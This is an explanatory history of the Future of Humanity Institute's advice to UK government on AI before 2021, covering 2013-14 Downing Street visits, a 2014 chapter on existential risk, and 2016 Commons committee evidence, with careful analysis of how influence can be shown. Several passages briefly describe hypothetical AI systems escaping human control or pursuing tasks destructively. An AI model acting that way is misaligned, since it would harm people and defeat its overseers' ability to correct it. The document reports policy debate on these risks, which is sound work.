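# How Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute advised governments on AI before 2021

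## The institute, its routes into government and how influence can be tested

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at the University of Oxford from 2005 to 2024, studied humanity's long-term prospects and what might cut them short. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded and directed it. Its central subject was existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, and from about 2011 it focused increasingly on artificial intelligence (AI). FHI mostly produced books and papers, but before 2021 its researchers also gave evidence to UK parliamentary committees, answered government consultations, met officials and took temporary jobs inside government. It is mostly easy to show that these contacts took place, but much harder to show that they changed anything. Judging their influence depends a good deal on what record each contact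 left and on how often governments take outside advice in any case.

### A three-year project that lasted nineteen

James Martin, the donor behind what is now the Oxford Martin School, funded the institute's first three years. Anders Sandberg, a long-serving FHI researcher, recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that early on FHI had only three salaried researchers besides the director, and that they sometimes took on less relevant topics to pay the bills. He warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete, which matters wherever it is the only source for a claim of influence.

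FHI was interested in policymakers for several reasons. The Martin School, under its director Ian Goldin, pressed its institutes to answer the "so what?" question about their research, and supported those that could. FHI itself aimed to pick neglected problems, show that someone could make progress on them, and then hand them to whoever was well placed to act, such as a research field, an industry or a ministry. There was also a reason specific to AI. Even if researchers worked out how to make an AI system safe, someone would still have to make sure that developers built and used the safe version, and governments were an obvious candidate.

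Universities also have a self-interested reason to seek policy influence and to claim it. The UK periodically audits their research and gives credit for effects outside academia, including effects on public policy. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, FHI's closest counterpart, explains this to its staff in a guide by Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes, *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*.

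FHI was short of money for a decade. Between 2005 and 2016, by Sandberg's account, about 60% of its funding came from the Martin School, 20% from the reinsurer Amlin and 20% from private donors. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which argued that machines much cleverer than people could be very hard to control, led to more funding. Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker, gave £1.6 million in 2017 and made a far larger award in July 2018. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* puts that award at up to £13,428,434 over three years, part of it conditional on FHI's success in hiring. Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) gives the total as £13.3 million, with £6 million up front, and calls it the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. According to Good Ventures, the foundation that gave alongside Open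 Philanthropy, the largest parts were for a training programme, biosecurity researchers and the AI governance team.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe joined FHI in 2017 to set up that team. It was later named the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and grew into FHI's largest group. The institute had around 40 staff just before the pandemic, but then it shrank. In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising, which left a large part of the 2018 grant unspent. GovAI left the university in 2021, and FHI closed in April 2024.

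When FHI first dealt with Downing Street, in 2013 and 2014, it was a small group without an AI governance team. It was at full strength, with money, staff and an AI policy team, from about 2017 to the start of 2020. Most of its submissions did not have an institute of 40 people behind them.

### Five ways in

The best-documented route is the select committee inquiry. A select committee is a group of members of the House of Commons or the House of Lords that investigates a subject and makes recommendations. It chooses a topic, publishes a call for evidence to which anyone may reply, and questions some people in person. Rios Rojas and colleagues describe how CSER responded to one such call, from the Lords, on AI. The staff drafted together in a shared online document, reduced their evidence to bullet points, kept the final paper short, and passed any later questions to whichever colleague knew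 the subject. Parliament normally publishes the written evidence and the transcripts, and the committee's report cites the evidence it draws on in footnotes, so an outsider can trace a sentence from a submission to a recommendation.

The government then owes the committee a written response to each recommendation, by convention within two months. It may reject them all, and its response is often late. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *House of Lords* (2026), the Leader of the Lords counted 29 of that House's committee reports since September 2024 that had not received a response in the recommended time, excluding those of three committees. Caygill (2021), in *Post-legislative scrutiny in the UK Parliament*, notes that an ad hoc Lords committee, which gets about nine months for a single inquiry, dissolves once it has reported and cannot follow up. The Lords committee on AI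 to which FHI gave evidence was of this kind.

In a consultation, the public body planning a policy starts the process by asking for comments. It may or may not publish each submission in full, but it usually publishes a summary of the responses with its decision. It has to take the responses seriously but doesn't have to answer each one, and a summary line such as "many respondents favoured stronger testing" doesn't identify those respondents. Unless a respondent publishes its own submission, there may be nothing to compare with the final policy.

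Either researchers or the government can initiate a private meeting. CSER's guide says that chances to advise the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of UK government, come by invitation, through contacts or when researchers propose it themselves. It recommends working with organisations that make introductions, and speaking from a script. UK departments publish lists of their ministers' meetings with outside organisations, with a few words on the subject of each, but they don't publish most officials' meetings. The government has no duty to reply to what it hears in private meetings, and often the only account comes from the visitor, who has an incentive to remember the conversation as important.

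A commissioned chapter is a text that an official requests from an expert for a government publication. In 2014 Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord of FHI contributed one, on existential risk from emerging technologies, to the annual report of the government's Chief Scientific Adviser. Their contribution is well documented, because the chapter is public and carries their names. But the government does not have to respond to its adviser's evidence papers, and publishing a chapter does not commit it to the contents.

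Unlike the other routes, secondment places a researcher inside a government department for some months, by agreement between the department and the employer and sometimes through a fellowship scheme. The secondee sees drafts and attends the meetings where people settle the wording. This is probably the best position from which to change a decision, but the influence is harder to trace than with the other routes because civil servants' advice is confidential and goes out under the department's name. Sandberg mentions secondment in only one sentence of his report, where he writes that several junior researchers were seconded to advise on technology policy.

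Counting written records will overstate the influence of committees relative to secondees. Committees leave a long paper trail but cannot make the government do anything, while secondees may shape a policy directly and leave little more than a line on a CV.

### Eight people before Parliament

Sandberg lists eight FHI staff whom Parliament invited to present: Bostrom, Ord, Dafoe, Gregory Lewis, Cassidy Nelson, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Michael Osborne and Michael Cohen. He gives no dates, committees or subjects. The phrase "present to the UK parliament" could cover a talk to an informal group of MPs as well as oral evidence to a select committee.

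The list appears in a passage about the years before the pandemic, but it also covers later years. Osborne and Cohen appeared together before the Commons Science and Technology Committee in January 2023, during its inquiry into AI governance. The other entries in the table are inferred from each person's field and the inquiries open at the time, and the table marks which dates are guesses.

| Person | Field of work | Subject and date of appearance | AI evidence before 2021? |
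|---|---|---|---|
| Owen Cotton-Barratt | Existential risk, research training | Robotics and AI, Commons, probably 2016 | Probably |
| Nick Bostrom | Director; superintelligence | AI, Lords, probably 2017 | Probably |
| Allan Dafoe | AI governance | Probably AI; date uncertain | Possibly |
| Toby Ord | Existential risk | Probably extreme risks in general, 2020 or later | Probably not |
| Gregory Lewis | Biosecurity | Probably biosecurity; date uncertain | Probably not |
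| Cassidy Nelson | Biosecurity | Probably biosecurity; date uncertain | Probably not |
| Michael Osborne | Machine learning, automation of jobs | Governance of AI, Commons, January 2023 | No, later |
| Michael Cohen | AI safety | Governance of AI, Commons, January 2023 | No, later |

On this reading, two or three of the eight belong to a history of FHI's advice on AI before 2021, far fewer than the list alone suggests. But the list leaves out written evidence, which needs no invitation.

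### Four levels of influence

People who say that an institute "influenced" a government can mean four different things. Access means that officials or legislators heard the advice. Citation means that an official document names the adviser. Adoption means that a public body took up the recommendation. Counterfactual influence means that the decision would have been different without the advice.

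An invented case shows how much access, citation and adoption can differ. Suppose that in 2017 a researcher writes to a parliamentary committee that any company using AI to run part of the electricity grid should have to report serious failures to the regulator within 72 hours. She has access if the committee publishes her paper and calls her in for questions. She is cited if its report quotes her, with a footnote, in a paragraph on infrastructure. Her proposal is adopted if the committee recommends the 72-hour rule, the government accepts it in its response, and an energy act includes it two years later.

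If the energy department had put the same rule in a draft bill six months before the inquiry opened, the act would have been the same without her involvement, and she would have fully reached the first three levels but not the fourth. If instead the department had planned to leave reporting voluntary and changed its plan after reading the committee's report, she could reasonably claim to have changed the law.

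The levels of influence can also occur out of order. A secondee might persuade a department to remove a bad clause, which would be counterfactual influence without any citation. Adoption comes in degrees. Governments often accept a recommendation "in principle", which can mean that they will act on it, that they think they already do, or that they want the committee to drop the matter.

### Why a match is weak evidence

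A resemblance between the advice and a later law does not prove influence, because good ideas, and fashionable ones, have many sources. The 72-hour deadline in the example is also the deadline for reporting a breach of personal data under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, so a drafter could have taken it from there without having heard of the researcher.

How much a match should count depends on how likely it was without the advice. In the odds form of Bayes' rule:

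odds after the match = odds before × (chance of the match if the drafters used the submission ÷ chance of the match if they did not)

Suppose, using made-up figures, that there was a 10% chance beforehand that the drafters worked from her paper, or odds of 1 to 9. They would write "72 hours" 90% of the time if they used it and 50% of the time if they did not, because the number is already widely discussed. The match is therefore 1.8 times as likely if they used her paper, which raises the probability that they did from 10% to only about 17%. Now suppose she had asked for a report within 60 hours of any "unexplained loss of operator control", and those exact terms appeared in the act. Drafters who used her paper might keep such odd wording only 30% of the time, but drafters who had never seen it would arrive at it perhaps 1% of the time. The match is now 30 times as likely if they used her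 paper, and the probability rises to about 77%. Distinctive wording therefore deserves much more weight than a shared theme, such as a general call for AI to be safe.

Even then, the wording shows only that somebody used the text. The drafters might have borrowed her phrase for a duty ministers had already decided on.

To show influence, the advice has to come before the decision, and the case is stronger if a document from before the advice shows that the government planned something else. Attribution also helps. An official's statement that a submission changed the department's position is better evidence than the adviser's own claim or a footnote, since committees cite dozens of submissions, some of them mainly out of courtesy.

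The hardest thing to show is that no other adviser was recommending the same thing. If six organisations ask for the same rule and the government brings it in, removing any one of them would probably have made no difference, even though the six together may have mattered a great deal. This problem runs throughout FHI's case, because CSER often answered the same inquiries and the two were hardly independent. Sandberg calls them sibling institutes, and CSER's founding executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had been FHI's administrator. Where both said the same thing, it makes more sense to credit a small network than to divide the credit between Oxford and Cambridge.

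### How often governments say yes

An accepted recommendation is also weaker evidence of influence if governments accept recommendations often. Meghan Benton and Meg Russell followed seven Commons select committees from 1997 to 2010 and found, in a study published in 2013, that the government accepted about 40% of the committees' recommendations.

Caygill's newer figures show about the same rate. He examined the 23 full inquiries that committees of either House held between 2008 and 2019 into how existing laws were working. These produced 573 recommendations, and the government accepted 40% of them, in whole or in part, within two to three months. He expects more to succeed over two or three years as pressure builds, so 40% probably understates the eventual rate.

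The Public Accounts Committee appears to do much better. It checks how departments spend public money, so many of its recommendations are for better administration, which few ministers oppose in principle. Researchers at the LSE counted 524 actions that the government had accepted from the committee in the parliamentary sessions of 2010 to 2012. Their journal article, *Implementing public accounts committee recommendations* (2022), puts the total number of recommendations at 615. The acceptance rate would then be about 85%, if each accepted action corresponds to one recommendation.

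What a committee asks for seems to matter a lot. In Caygill's sample, 40% of the recommendations required little or no government action, and only 85 of the 573, or 15%, called for legislation. He agrees with Benton and Russell that committees, which can persuade but not compel, tend to make requests that a government can easily grant. An accepted recommendation that a department should "keep the matter under review" is therefore almost no evidence of influence, while an accepted recommendation to pass a law or create a new body is much stronger evidence.

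A government may accept a recommendation without carrying it out, so acceptance has to be checked against later action. The LSE researchers followed the 524 accepted actions in their study through the government's published progress reports. By November 2020 the government reported that it had carried out 93.7% of them and gone back on its acceptance of 2.7%. The researchers found that these self-reports give little information on how promptly or how well departments acted, and that the loose reporting style leaves room for gaming.

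These percentages measure what happens to a committee's recommendations, so they don't apply directly to a witness, who must first get a proposal into the committee's report. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a committee took up one in ten of the specific proposals it received and the government accepted 40% of those. Each proposal would then have a 4% chance of acceptance. By that standard, even a handful of adopted proposals would be a good result for FHI, provided they were its own and not also made by many other witnesses.

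The figures for the Lords are even less reliable. Connolly (2022), in *A history of select committee scrutiny in the House of Lords*, found almost no scholarship on that House's investigative committees, and much of what exists was written by peers about committees they had sat on. Caygill's sample includes Lords committees, but only those reviewing laws already in force, and in 2017 the UK had no AI act to review.

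## Downing Street meetings and the Chief Scientific Adviser's report, 2013 to 2014

FHI announced two early visits to 10 Downing Street, one by Toby Ord and one by Nick Bostrom. The two announcements total five sentences and contain nearly everything on record about what happened.

Ord met one of the Prime Minister's special advisers, who are political appointees rather than permanent civil servants. According to FHI, they discussed the dangers of new technologies, ways of thinking about the future, and the need for good institutions to oversee technological research. FHI's undated announcement places the meeting "last week". The announcement had a lower post number on FHI's website than the item on Bostrom's visit, so Ord may have gone first.

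Bostrom's visit was on 12 November 2013. FHI did not say whom he met, only that his advice ranged "from existential risk to more effective institutions". Neither announcement mentions AI. The subject probably came up, since Bostrom was then writing *Superintelligence*, but this is a guess.

The government's own records don't help, because 10 Downing Street's *No.10 Special Advisers*, the official return for October to December 2013, covers only gifts, hospitality and meetings with media executives. A conversation with an academic would not be listed unless the academic also bought the adviser a meal. Imperial College is listed for a breakfast and the University of Birmingham for a dinner. The only entry for 12 November is one adviser's lunch with Channel 4.

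The University of Oxford described Bostrom's influence in *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, an impact case study it submitted to the national research audit. The latest dated event in the case study is from April 2013, so Oxford probably finished it before his Downing Street visit. It lists advice to a US State Department forum, the arms manufacturer BAE Systems and the insurer Amlin, but it doesn't name any British government department, though Oxford had every reason to include one. The Downing Street visit may therefore have been among Bostrom's first contacts with central government in the UK. FHI's own accounts of the period are also thin, and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* found no annual reports for 2011 to 2015.

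All this establishes access, but no outsider can tell what either man recommended, let alone whether anyone acted on it.

### An invitation to write about extinction

People in the same circle at the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity that tries to work out how to do the most good, were also visiting Whitehall. Niel Bowerman, who worked there, reported in *Good policy ideas that won’t happen (yet)* (2014) that the charity had held over a dozen meetings with UK policymakers in a year. He counted two successes on technological risk: a report that senior civil servants, advisers and politicians had read, and an invitation to contribute a chapter on existential risk to the annual report of the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, Sir Mark Walport.

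Nick Beckstead and Ord wrote the chapter, and three organisations took some credit for it. Bowerman wrote that "we" had received the invitation. FHI announced the chapter as the work of its researchers. The Oxford Martin School (2014) presented Ord as a fellow of its Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, which Bostrom also directed. None explained how the invitation came about. Ian Goldin, the School's director, wrote another chapter of the same volume, so he is one person who could have introduced Beckstead and Ord.

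Walport's report came out on 19 November 2014 in two volumes, a short main volume with his recommendations and a much longer one with 12 chapters of evidence by outside experts. According to a notice at the front of the evidence volume, the views in it are not the policy of any government.

In *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (2014), Beckstead and Ord begin by conceding most of the case for innovation. Over 150 years, average income in the UK had risen more than sevenfold and life expectancy had doubled, even with the harm from all industrial accidents in that period included. They worry about a few future technologies that could cause damage on an unprecedented scale.

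They use a short calculation to explain why they worry more about technology than about asteroids. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1 in 500 chance of wiping us out in each century, the chance of our having lasted this long would be

(1 − 1/500)^2,000 ≈ 1.8%

so the natural risk is probably lower than that. *Homo erectus* lasted about 1.8 million years, which suggests a limit nearer 1 in 5,000. (Beckstead and Ord put the chance of surviving 18,000 centuries at that rate below 2%. It is actually about 2.7%, which makes no difference to the argument.) For human-made risks the little evidence available looks much worse. John F. Kennedy later put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, and a species that runs such risks will not last thousands of centuries.

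Reasoning from our own survival has a known problem, which Bostrom and Sandberg had helped to describe in a 2010 paper that Oxford's case study summarises. A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to do the calculation, so any observers will find that they have survived, however great the danger was. Beckstead and Ord partly avoid this by also citing the median lifespan of mammal species, which is about 2.2 million years.

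They then explain why governments would neglect such risks even though everyone would prefer to survive. Protection from extinction is a global public good. Everyone benefits from it, whoever pays, so even a large country that looks after its own citizens has reason to spend too little. The precautions are speculative, which makes agreement difficult. The burden of regulation falls on a few regulators and industries, who notice it, while the benefits go to everyone and are mostly invisible. Many of the people who would benefit have not been born. Governments also can't learn to manage these risks by trial and error, as they do with smaller ones.

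These are good reasons to expect too little spending on a real risk, but they can't show that a particular risk is real. For AI, Beckstead and Ord had to rely on expert opinion, and the experts disagreed.

### The evidence on AI

In 2012 Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked the 100 most-cited AI researchers when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Only 29 replied. Their median answers were 2024 for a 10% chance, 2050 for a 50% chance and 2070 for a 90% chance. On average, they put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, meaning an existential catastrophe, at 8%.

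Beckstead and Ord advise against taking these numbers at face value. Knowing how to build AI systems doesn't make researchers good at forecasting how those systems will affect society, and past predictions about AI have a mixed record. The percentages express personal confidence, and the 29 may not have been typical of the field. Beckstead and Ord don't mention that Bostrom ran the institute where Beckstead worked.

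Beckstead and Ord compare the survey with a panel of about 20 leading researchers held in February 2009 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main professional society. The group that considered long-term outcomes was sceptical that machines would improve themselves explosively or escape human control on a large scale, and wanted to tell the public how unlikely these outcomes were. Beckstead and Ord object that the panel gave no reasons for its scepticism and included none of the people whose worries it dismissed. They add that Stuart Russell, author of the most widely used AI textbook, had begun to discuss AI publicly as a possible existential risk.

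They conclude only that nobody could rule out a genuine risk, so the government should investigate further and include long-term risks from AI in its horizon scanning, the search for early signs of important developments. At the end of the chapter they recommend much the same for all the technologies they discuss, along with foresight programmes, risk assessments and policy-oriented research. They do not propose a new body or law to deal with AI, or name a department that should act. A government could agree with all of it and change very little, so it is hard to tell whether one later adopted the advice.

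### A brief with bigger requests

Two months earlier, Beckstead and Ord had co-written a much bolder report, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), with Bostrom, Bowerman, Owen Cotton-Barratt, the philosopher William MacAskill and CSER's Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. It is probably the report that Bowerman said had circulated in several departments, since he described its subject with the same phrase as the title, though officials may have seen an earlier draft.

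The seven describe four dangerous technologies: synthetic biology, geoengineering, manufacturing in small home factories, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can think and plan in every domain that people can. They worry that the first country or group to build AGI might gain a decisive advantage over all the others, and that a system cleverer than people might find a destructive way to carry out its task.

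The brief is less careful with evidence than the chapter. It presents a 10% chance of AGI within two decades as what "the leading AI researchers believe", without mentioning how few people had answered the survey. It dates the survey to 2012, but the footnote cites a 2011 report.

It also includes an economic estimate that the chapter lacks. The world economy produced about $70 trillion a year, so at a 3% discount rate all future output was worth more than $2,000 trillion, even without growth. Suppose the chance of a technological catastrophe this century is 10%, or 0.1% a year, and that a catastrophe would destroy a tenth of that value. The expected loss is then

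0.001 × 0.1 × $2,000 trillion = $200 billion a year

The 10% figure is the weak point because it comes from a poll at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks, whose attendees were probably more worried about catastrophe than most experts. Also, $200 billion would be a reasonable price only for measures that removed the risk completely.

The two documents differ more in their recommendations. The table compares some of the brief's proposals with the chapter and Walport's main volume.

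| Proposal | Brief, September 2014 | Chapter, November 2014 | Main volume, November 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include these risks in horizon scanning | Yes | Yes | Yes, in one sentence |
| Include them in risk registers | Yes | Only "risk and uncertainty assessments" | No; wants the existing register developed for other purposes |
| Commission an independent review, like the Stern Review on climate change | Yes | No | No |
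| Let scientists report safety concerns anonymously to government | Yes | No | No |
| Make institutes that do dangerous research insure against catastrophe | Yes | No | No |
| Subsidise safe virtual environments for testing AI | Yes | No | No |

The testing environments are the brief's only proposal specific to AI, while several are specific to synthetic biology. Most of the proposals, such as a Stern-style review of technological risk, are concrete enough that it would be clear whether the government had adopted them.

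Neither document explains why the chapter asks for so much less. Perhaps the Government Office for Science had requested evidence and wanted to write the recommendations itself. Bowerman's experience may also have made the group more cautious, since he had concluded that significant policy changes in these areas would need more groundwork to win majority support.

### One mention in the main volume

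Walport and Craig (2014) refer to the chapter once in *Innovation*. (Claire Craig was director of the Government Office for Science.) They warn readers to "be careful of the 'Pandora's box' argument", the idea that a new technology may have unforeseen consequences that threaten the human race. They credit Beckstead and Ord with describing the difficulties of a "very narrow class of risk" about which there is little evidence, and agree that "we must constantly scan the horizon". But they add that humans opened Pandora's box when they discovered fire.

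The chapter's one citation is in a passage that mostly warns against its subject. The main volume doesn't mention AI, and none of its calls for action concerns existential risk.

Walport and Craig also worried that regulators had strong reasons to be too cautious, since they get into trouble for allowing something harmful but usually not for blocking something useful. Beckstead and Ord, by contrast, thought that political incentives would lead to too little regulation. Both could be right, since an established drug regulator may be too strict while nobody regulates a technology that barely exists. But a minister who read only the main volume would have come away thinking about excessive caution.

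At least one organisation read it that way. Two days after publication, the Royal Society of Biology's *Innovation and GM* (2014), an article about supporting the life sciences, repeated the Pandora's box warning as Walport's advice to discuss specific applications of a technology instead.

One other passage, which is not about AI, might draw on the chapter, though the evidence is weak. Walport and Craig suggest that decisions should have an international dimension when one country's innovation endangers another, and they give the example of geoengineering by spraying aerosols or adding minerals to the sea. Huw Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge had used almost the same two examples in a case study printed inside Beckstead and Ord's chapter, but these are among the best-known geoengineering proposals.

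### How far the influence went

The chapter gave its authors access and an official citation. The only sign that its advice was adopted is one sentence about horizon scanning, which the government's adviser wrote, not ministers. It is hard to find evidence that the chapter changed anything beyond the wording of that paragraph. The brief may have had more influence, if as many senior people read it as Bowerman believed, but he co-wrote it and didn't name any decision that it changed. His admission that the policies lacked support is more convincing, because he had no reason to understate his own success.

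The National Risk Register, the government's public list of possible civil emergencies, is not a clear test of whether this advice had any influence. Walport and Craig wanted the government to develop the register, but as a guide to priorities for infrastructure and resilience. Beckstead and Ord did not mention it. The brief did call for these risks to be included in risk registers, so an AI entry in a later edition would match that request, but only in the most general way. Linking the entry to the brief would require a document or an official's account showing that the people who compiled the register had used the brief.

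The Future of Humanity Institute (2021) still complained, seven years after the chapter, that extreme risks rarely received the attention they deserved from the UK. But in the same year CSER, part of the same network, welcomed the government's recognition that catastrophic and existential risks were a separate category that needed its own strategy. That is close to what Beckstead and Ord had argued, but by then FHI and CSER had been making the argument for years through other channels, and a pandemic had made it much easier to accept.

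Unlike a private meeting, the commissioned chapter let Beckstead and Ord choose wording that would stay fixed, and it reached officials they would never have met. Appearing in a government report made the subject look more respectable than a brief from the institute could. It also made it easy to overstate what had happened. FHI told its readers that "the report" described the risks posed by AI, when only the chapter did.

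A meeting lets an official ask questions and lets the adviser address a pending decision. If either Downing Street visit changed anything, it was probably in this way. But a visit benefits the visitor's reputation whether or not it changes anything. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Dr Toby Ord*, a current biography, lists the UK Prime Minister's Office among the bodies he has advised, without describing the advice.

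## The House of Commons inquiry into robotics and AI, 2016

In March 2016 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into robotics and AI, and FHI sent written evidence and supplied a witness. The committee chose the subject after it asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its approach to AI and, according to the committee's report *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), the government could not produce one. This was a good moment to offer advice, since ministers had no stated position to defend. But FHI's influence is also harder to show, because there is no earlier plan to compare with what the government did later.

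The committee asked about jobs and skills, economic benefits, research funding, and social, legal and ethical issues. FHI's concerns fitted only the last of these. The background on the committee's web page, *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*, is all industrial policy. It mentions that the government had named robotics one of its "Eight Great Technologies" and had agreed in March 2015 to set up a leadership council for the field. FHI was a small part of the inquiry, which received 67 written submissions and heard 12 witnesses.

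### The written evidence

FHI wrote its main submission with CSER, the Future of Life Institute and the Global Priorities Project. The Future of Life Institute is an American charity concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, and FHI ran the Global Priorities Project with the Centre for Effective Altruism. In its report, the committee credited the four organisations with proposing a "Warnock-Style" commission on AI. The philosopher Mary Warnock had chaired an inquiry into the ethics of IVF in the early 1980s, and Parliament later created a permanent regulator for fertility treatment.

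Oxford Martin School (2016) gave a fuller list of FHI's recommendations six days after the committee reported:

- The government should take a broad and global view of AI.
- There should be industry and government regulatory bodies to ensure that development is safe and responsible.
- A standing body of AI researchers, social scientists, ethicists, and representatives of industry and ministries should help researchers, technologists and policymakers to work together.

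The list probably combines two documents. Owen Cotton-Barratt, the FHI researcher who appeared before the committee, also sent written evidence under his own name. In it he gave an almost identical list of members for a "community of interest", which the committee quotes. The reference number suggests that he sent this evidence well after the joint submission, perhaps in reply to follow-up questions. So it isn't certain that the four organisations asked for a standing body. A Warnock-style commission would not be one, because Warnock's committee disbanded after reporting.

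The Future of Humanity Institute described two more pieces of advice in its notice about Cotton-Barratt's evidence: governments should not act on the unstated assumption that AI has a clear upper limit, and groups studying AI might do better to agree on broad principles than on narrow recommendations. Suppose a hospital regulator allowed diagnostic software without further checks because it assumed a doctor would always notice the software's mistakes. The rule would work only while doctors were better than the software at diagnosis, and people might forget to change it afterwards.

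People close to FHI also made separate submissions. The Global Priorities Project sent one, Simon Beard of CSER wrote about the uncertainty in estimating long-term risks, and CSER's co-founder Huw Price wrote in a personal capacity, in coordination with Beard. Including the joint submission and Cotton-Barratt's own, this small circle submitted at least five documents.

Price made the most specific request among those whose full text is still public. Price's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* starts with I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park and who tried in 1965 to estimate the value of an ultra-intelligent machine. Good took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth £100 billion and guessed that the machine might be worth a million times as much, or one "mega-Keynes". He added that he did not know whether the value would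 be positive or negative.

Price thought this was still roughly the position 50 years later, except that the commercial and military reasons to build such machines had become much more obvious. Nobody could say when they would arrive, since that might depend on an unknown number of conceptual advances. He concluded that no single intervention could settle the matter, and that the government should create a standing body to monitor the field, advise on it and keep technologists, academics and policymakers talking. He wanted its remit to be explicitly long-term, because short-term concerns would otherwise always displace long-term ones. It would come under the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, whose office had published Beckstead and Ord's chapter less than two years earlier.

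### The first panel and the Terminator

Cotton-Barratt gave oral evidence on 24 May 2016, in the second half of the inquiry's first session. He was present for the first half, and the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's transcript, *Oral evidence* (2016), suggests that the earlier discussion was unhelpful to his subject.

The four witnesses on the first panel represented the UK Atomic Energy Authority's robotics centre, the research councils, the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, whose 2009 panel had been sceptical about extreme risks. Nicola Blackwood, the committee's chair, opened by quoting Elon Musk's remark that developing AI was like "summoning the demon". Nick Jennings of the Royal Society group replied that general AI was an extremely long way off.

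Graham Stringer MP then apologised for asking "the 'Terminator' question", whether AI might get out of control as it does in the film. Rob Buckingham, who ran the robotics centre, said that people who focused too much on science fiction would miss the important thing, the effect on jobs and growth. Jennings said that such a machine would not trouble anyone in the room in their lifetime. Jim Dowd MP moved on to *Star Trek* and Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, and Blackwood closed the session by drawing everyone back from "the apocalyptic abyss".

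Before Cotton-Barratt gave evidence, several experts had told the MPs that the long-term question was a distraction from the practical ones. His fellow witness, Richard Moyes, ran Article 36, an organisation that works to prevent unacceptable harm from weapons. Moyes said at once that he had no idea how general AI would develop. Cotton-Barratt answered 20 of the 29 questions put to the two men and Moyes answered 14, including five that both answered.

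### What Cotton-Barratt told the committee

Blackwood first asked how close general-purpose intelligent machines were. Cotton-Barratt said that it was extremely hard to be confident, and cited several surveys of AI researchers. The average expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance of arriving in the 2020s. He acknowledged that people who choose to work on AI may be optimistic about it, but thought they still knew the technology better than outsiders. Blackwood then told Moyes that the potential for general AI in the 2020s was 10%, presenting a rough average of personal guesses as fact.

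She also asked what legislators should do now. Cotton-Barratt told her that it was too early for definitive answers to the long-term questions and that Parliament shouldn't try to supply them. But he said Parliament would be making rules for the systems of the next few years anyway, and such rules tend to last, so it should ask whether each one would still make sense if the systems became radically more capable. He added that other countries might follow Britain if it set a good example.

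The next several questions were about weapons and went to Moyes. He wanted a person to specify the target of each attack, and worried that a commander could not judge where a weapon would strike if it roamed over a wide area for a long time. Cotton-Barratt then suggested that machine decisions to take lives might be "a natural bright line" that society should think carefully before crossing, even if crossing it looked beneficial in the short term. He finished by saying that the matter was complicated and he was not sure. Neither account of FHI's recommendations includes this suggestion, and he probably would not have raised the subject with a different fellow witness.

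Stringer returned to the problem of control, asking how anyone could check that a system that learns and plans was still doing what people intended. Cotton-Barratt said that engineers understood such systems' learning algorithms but not how the systems then made decisions, and he called for more research on this. Transparency could vary in who was able to understand the system (its programmers, its users or anyone who looked) and in how much detail they understood it.

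Stringer asked whether a lack of transparency would limit the use of AI in surgery, since a patient can't question a machine before consenting. Cotton-Barratt replied, "It could." Stringer called this a political answer. Cotton-Barratt then said that people might accept an opaque system if statistics showed it was safer, but that this would have a downside, and perhaps they should be unhappy about accepting it.

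Blackwood asked whether research on verifying such systems was rare because it was too early or because too few people were doing it. Cotton-Barratt replied that for most technologies it would be too early, since safety research gets easier once there is something to test. AI was an exception only because its effects might be so extreme that it was worth trying to design for safety in advance. This was one of the best arguments of the session, because it dealt with the objection that the first panel had left unanswered. But an MP who doubted that the effects would be extreme had no reason to accept it, and Cotton-Barratt had little time to change such an MP's mind.

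Chris Green MP asked how to give machines values that match our own, a question known as the alignment problem. Cotton-Barratt said that many of the people worried about long-term AI were working on it but were still drawing up research agendas. Green also brought up *Demolition Man*, a film in which machines fine people for swearing. Cotton-Barratt agreed that surveillance was a real concern, though less so in Britain than in countries with weaker democracies. Discussing Google's use of hospital data, he pointed out that better algorithms extract more information from the same data, so patients lose privacy even if they share nothing more.

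Matt Warman MP then asked whether Britain needed a council for AI as well as the data science ethics council that the government was about to set up. Cotton-Barratt thought the data council was probably the right level for now, since much of data science used the same algorithms as AI, but that the question might need another look in a few years. It is odd that he didn't argue for the commission on AI that his institute had just requested in a joint written submission, since it was the submission's most concrete proposal.

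Blackwood ended by mentioning *Captain America: Civil War* and asking how government could prepare society. Cotton-Barratt repeated that government should allow for future improvements when writing rules, and said that it should support research, either in universities or internally. He said that reasonable people disagreed about how hard it would be to make machines act in line with human interests, and that the government should not assume it would be easy.

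Cotton-Barratt answered carefully and said several times that he did not know enough to reply. His answers gave the committee little to recommend, since he did not name a sum, a department or a law. By contrast, Philip Nelson, speaking for the research councils on the first panel, had suggested about half a dozen robotics hubs costing hundreds of millions of pounds. Moyes wanted the government to support more formal talks on autonomous weapons at the United Nations.

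The committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) from 28 June shows that another person on Sandberg's list of FHI staff, Michael Osborne, was also a witness. He gave evidence on AI again in 2023. But the committee introduced him in 2016 as an Oxford professor of machine learning and did not mention FHI. He and Carl Frey submitted research suggesting that 35% of British jobs were at high risk of automation within 10 to 20 years.

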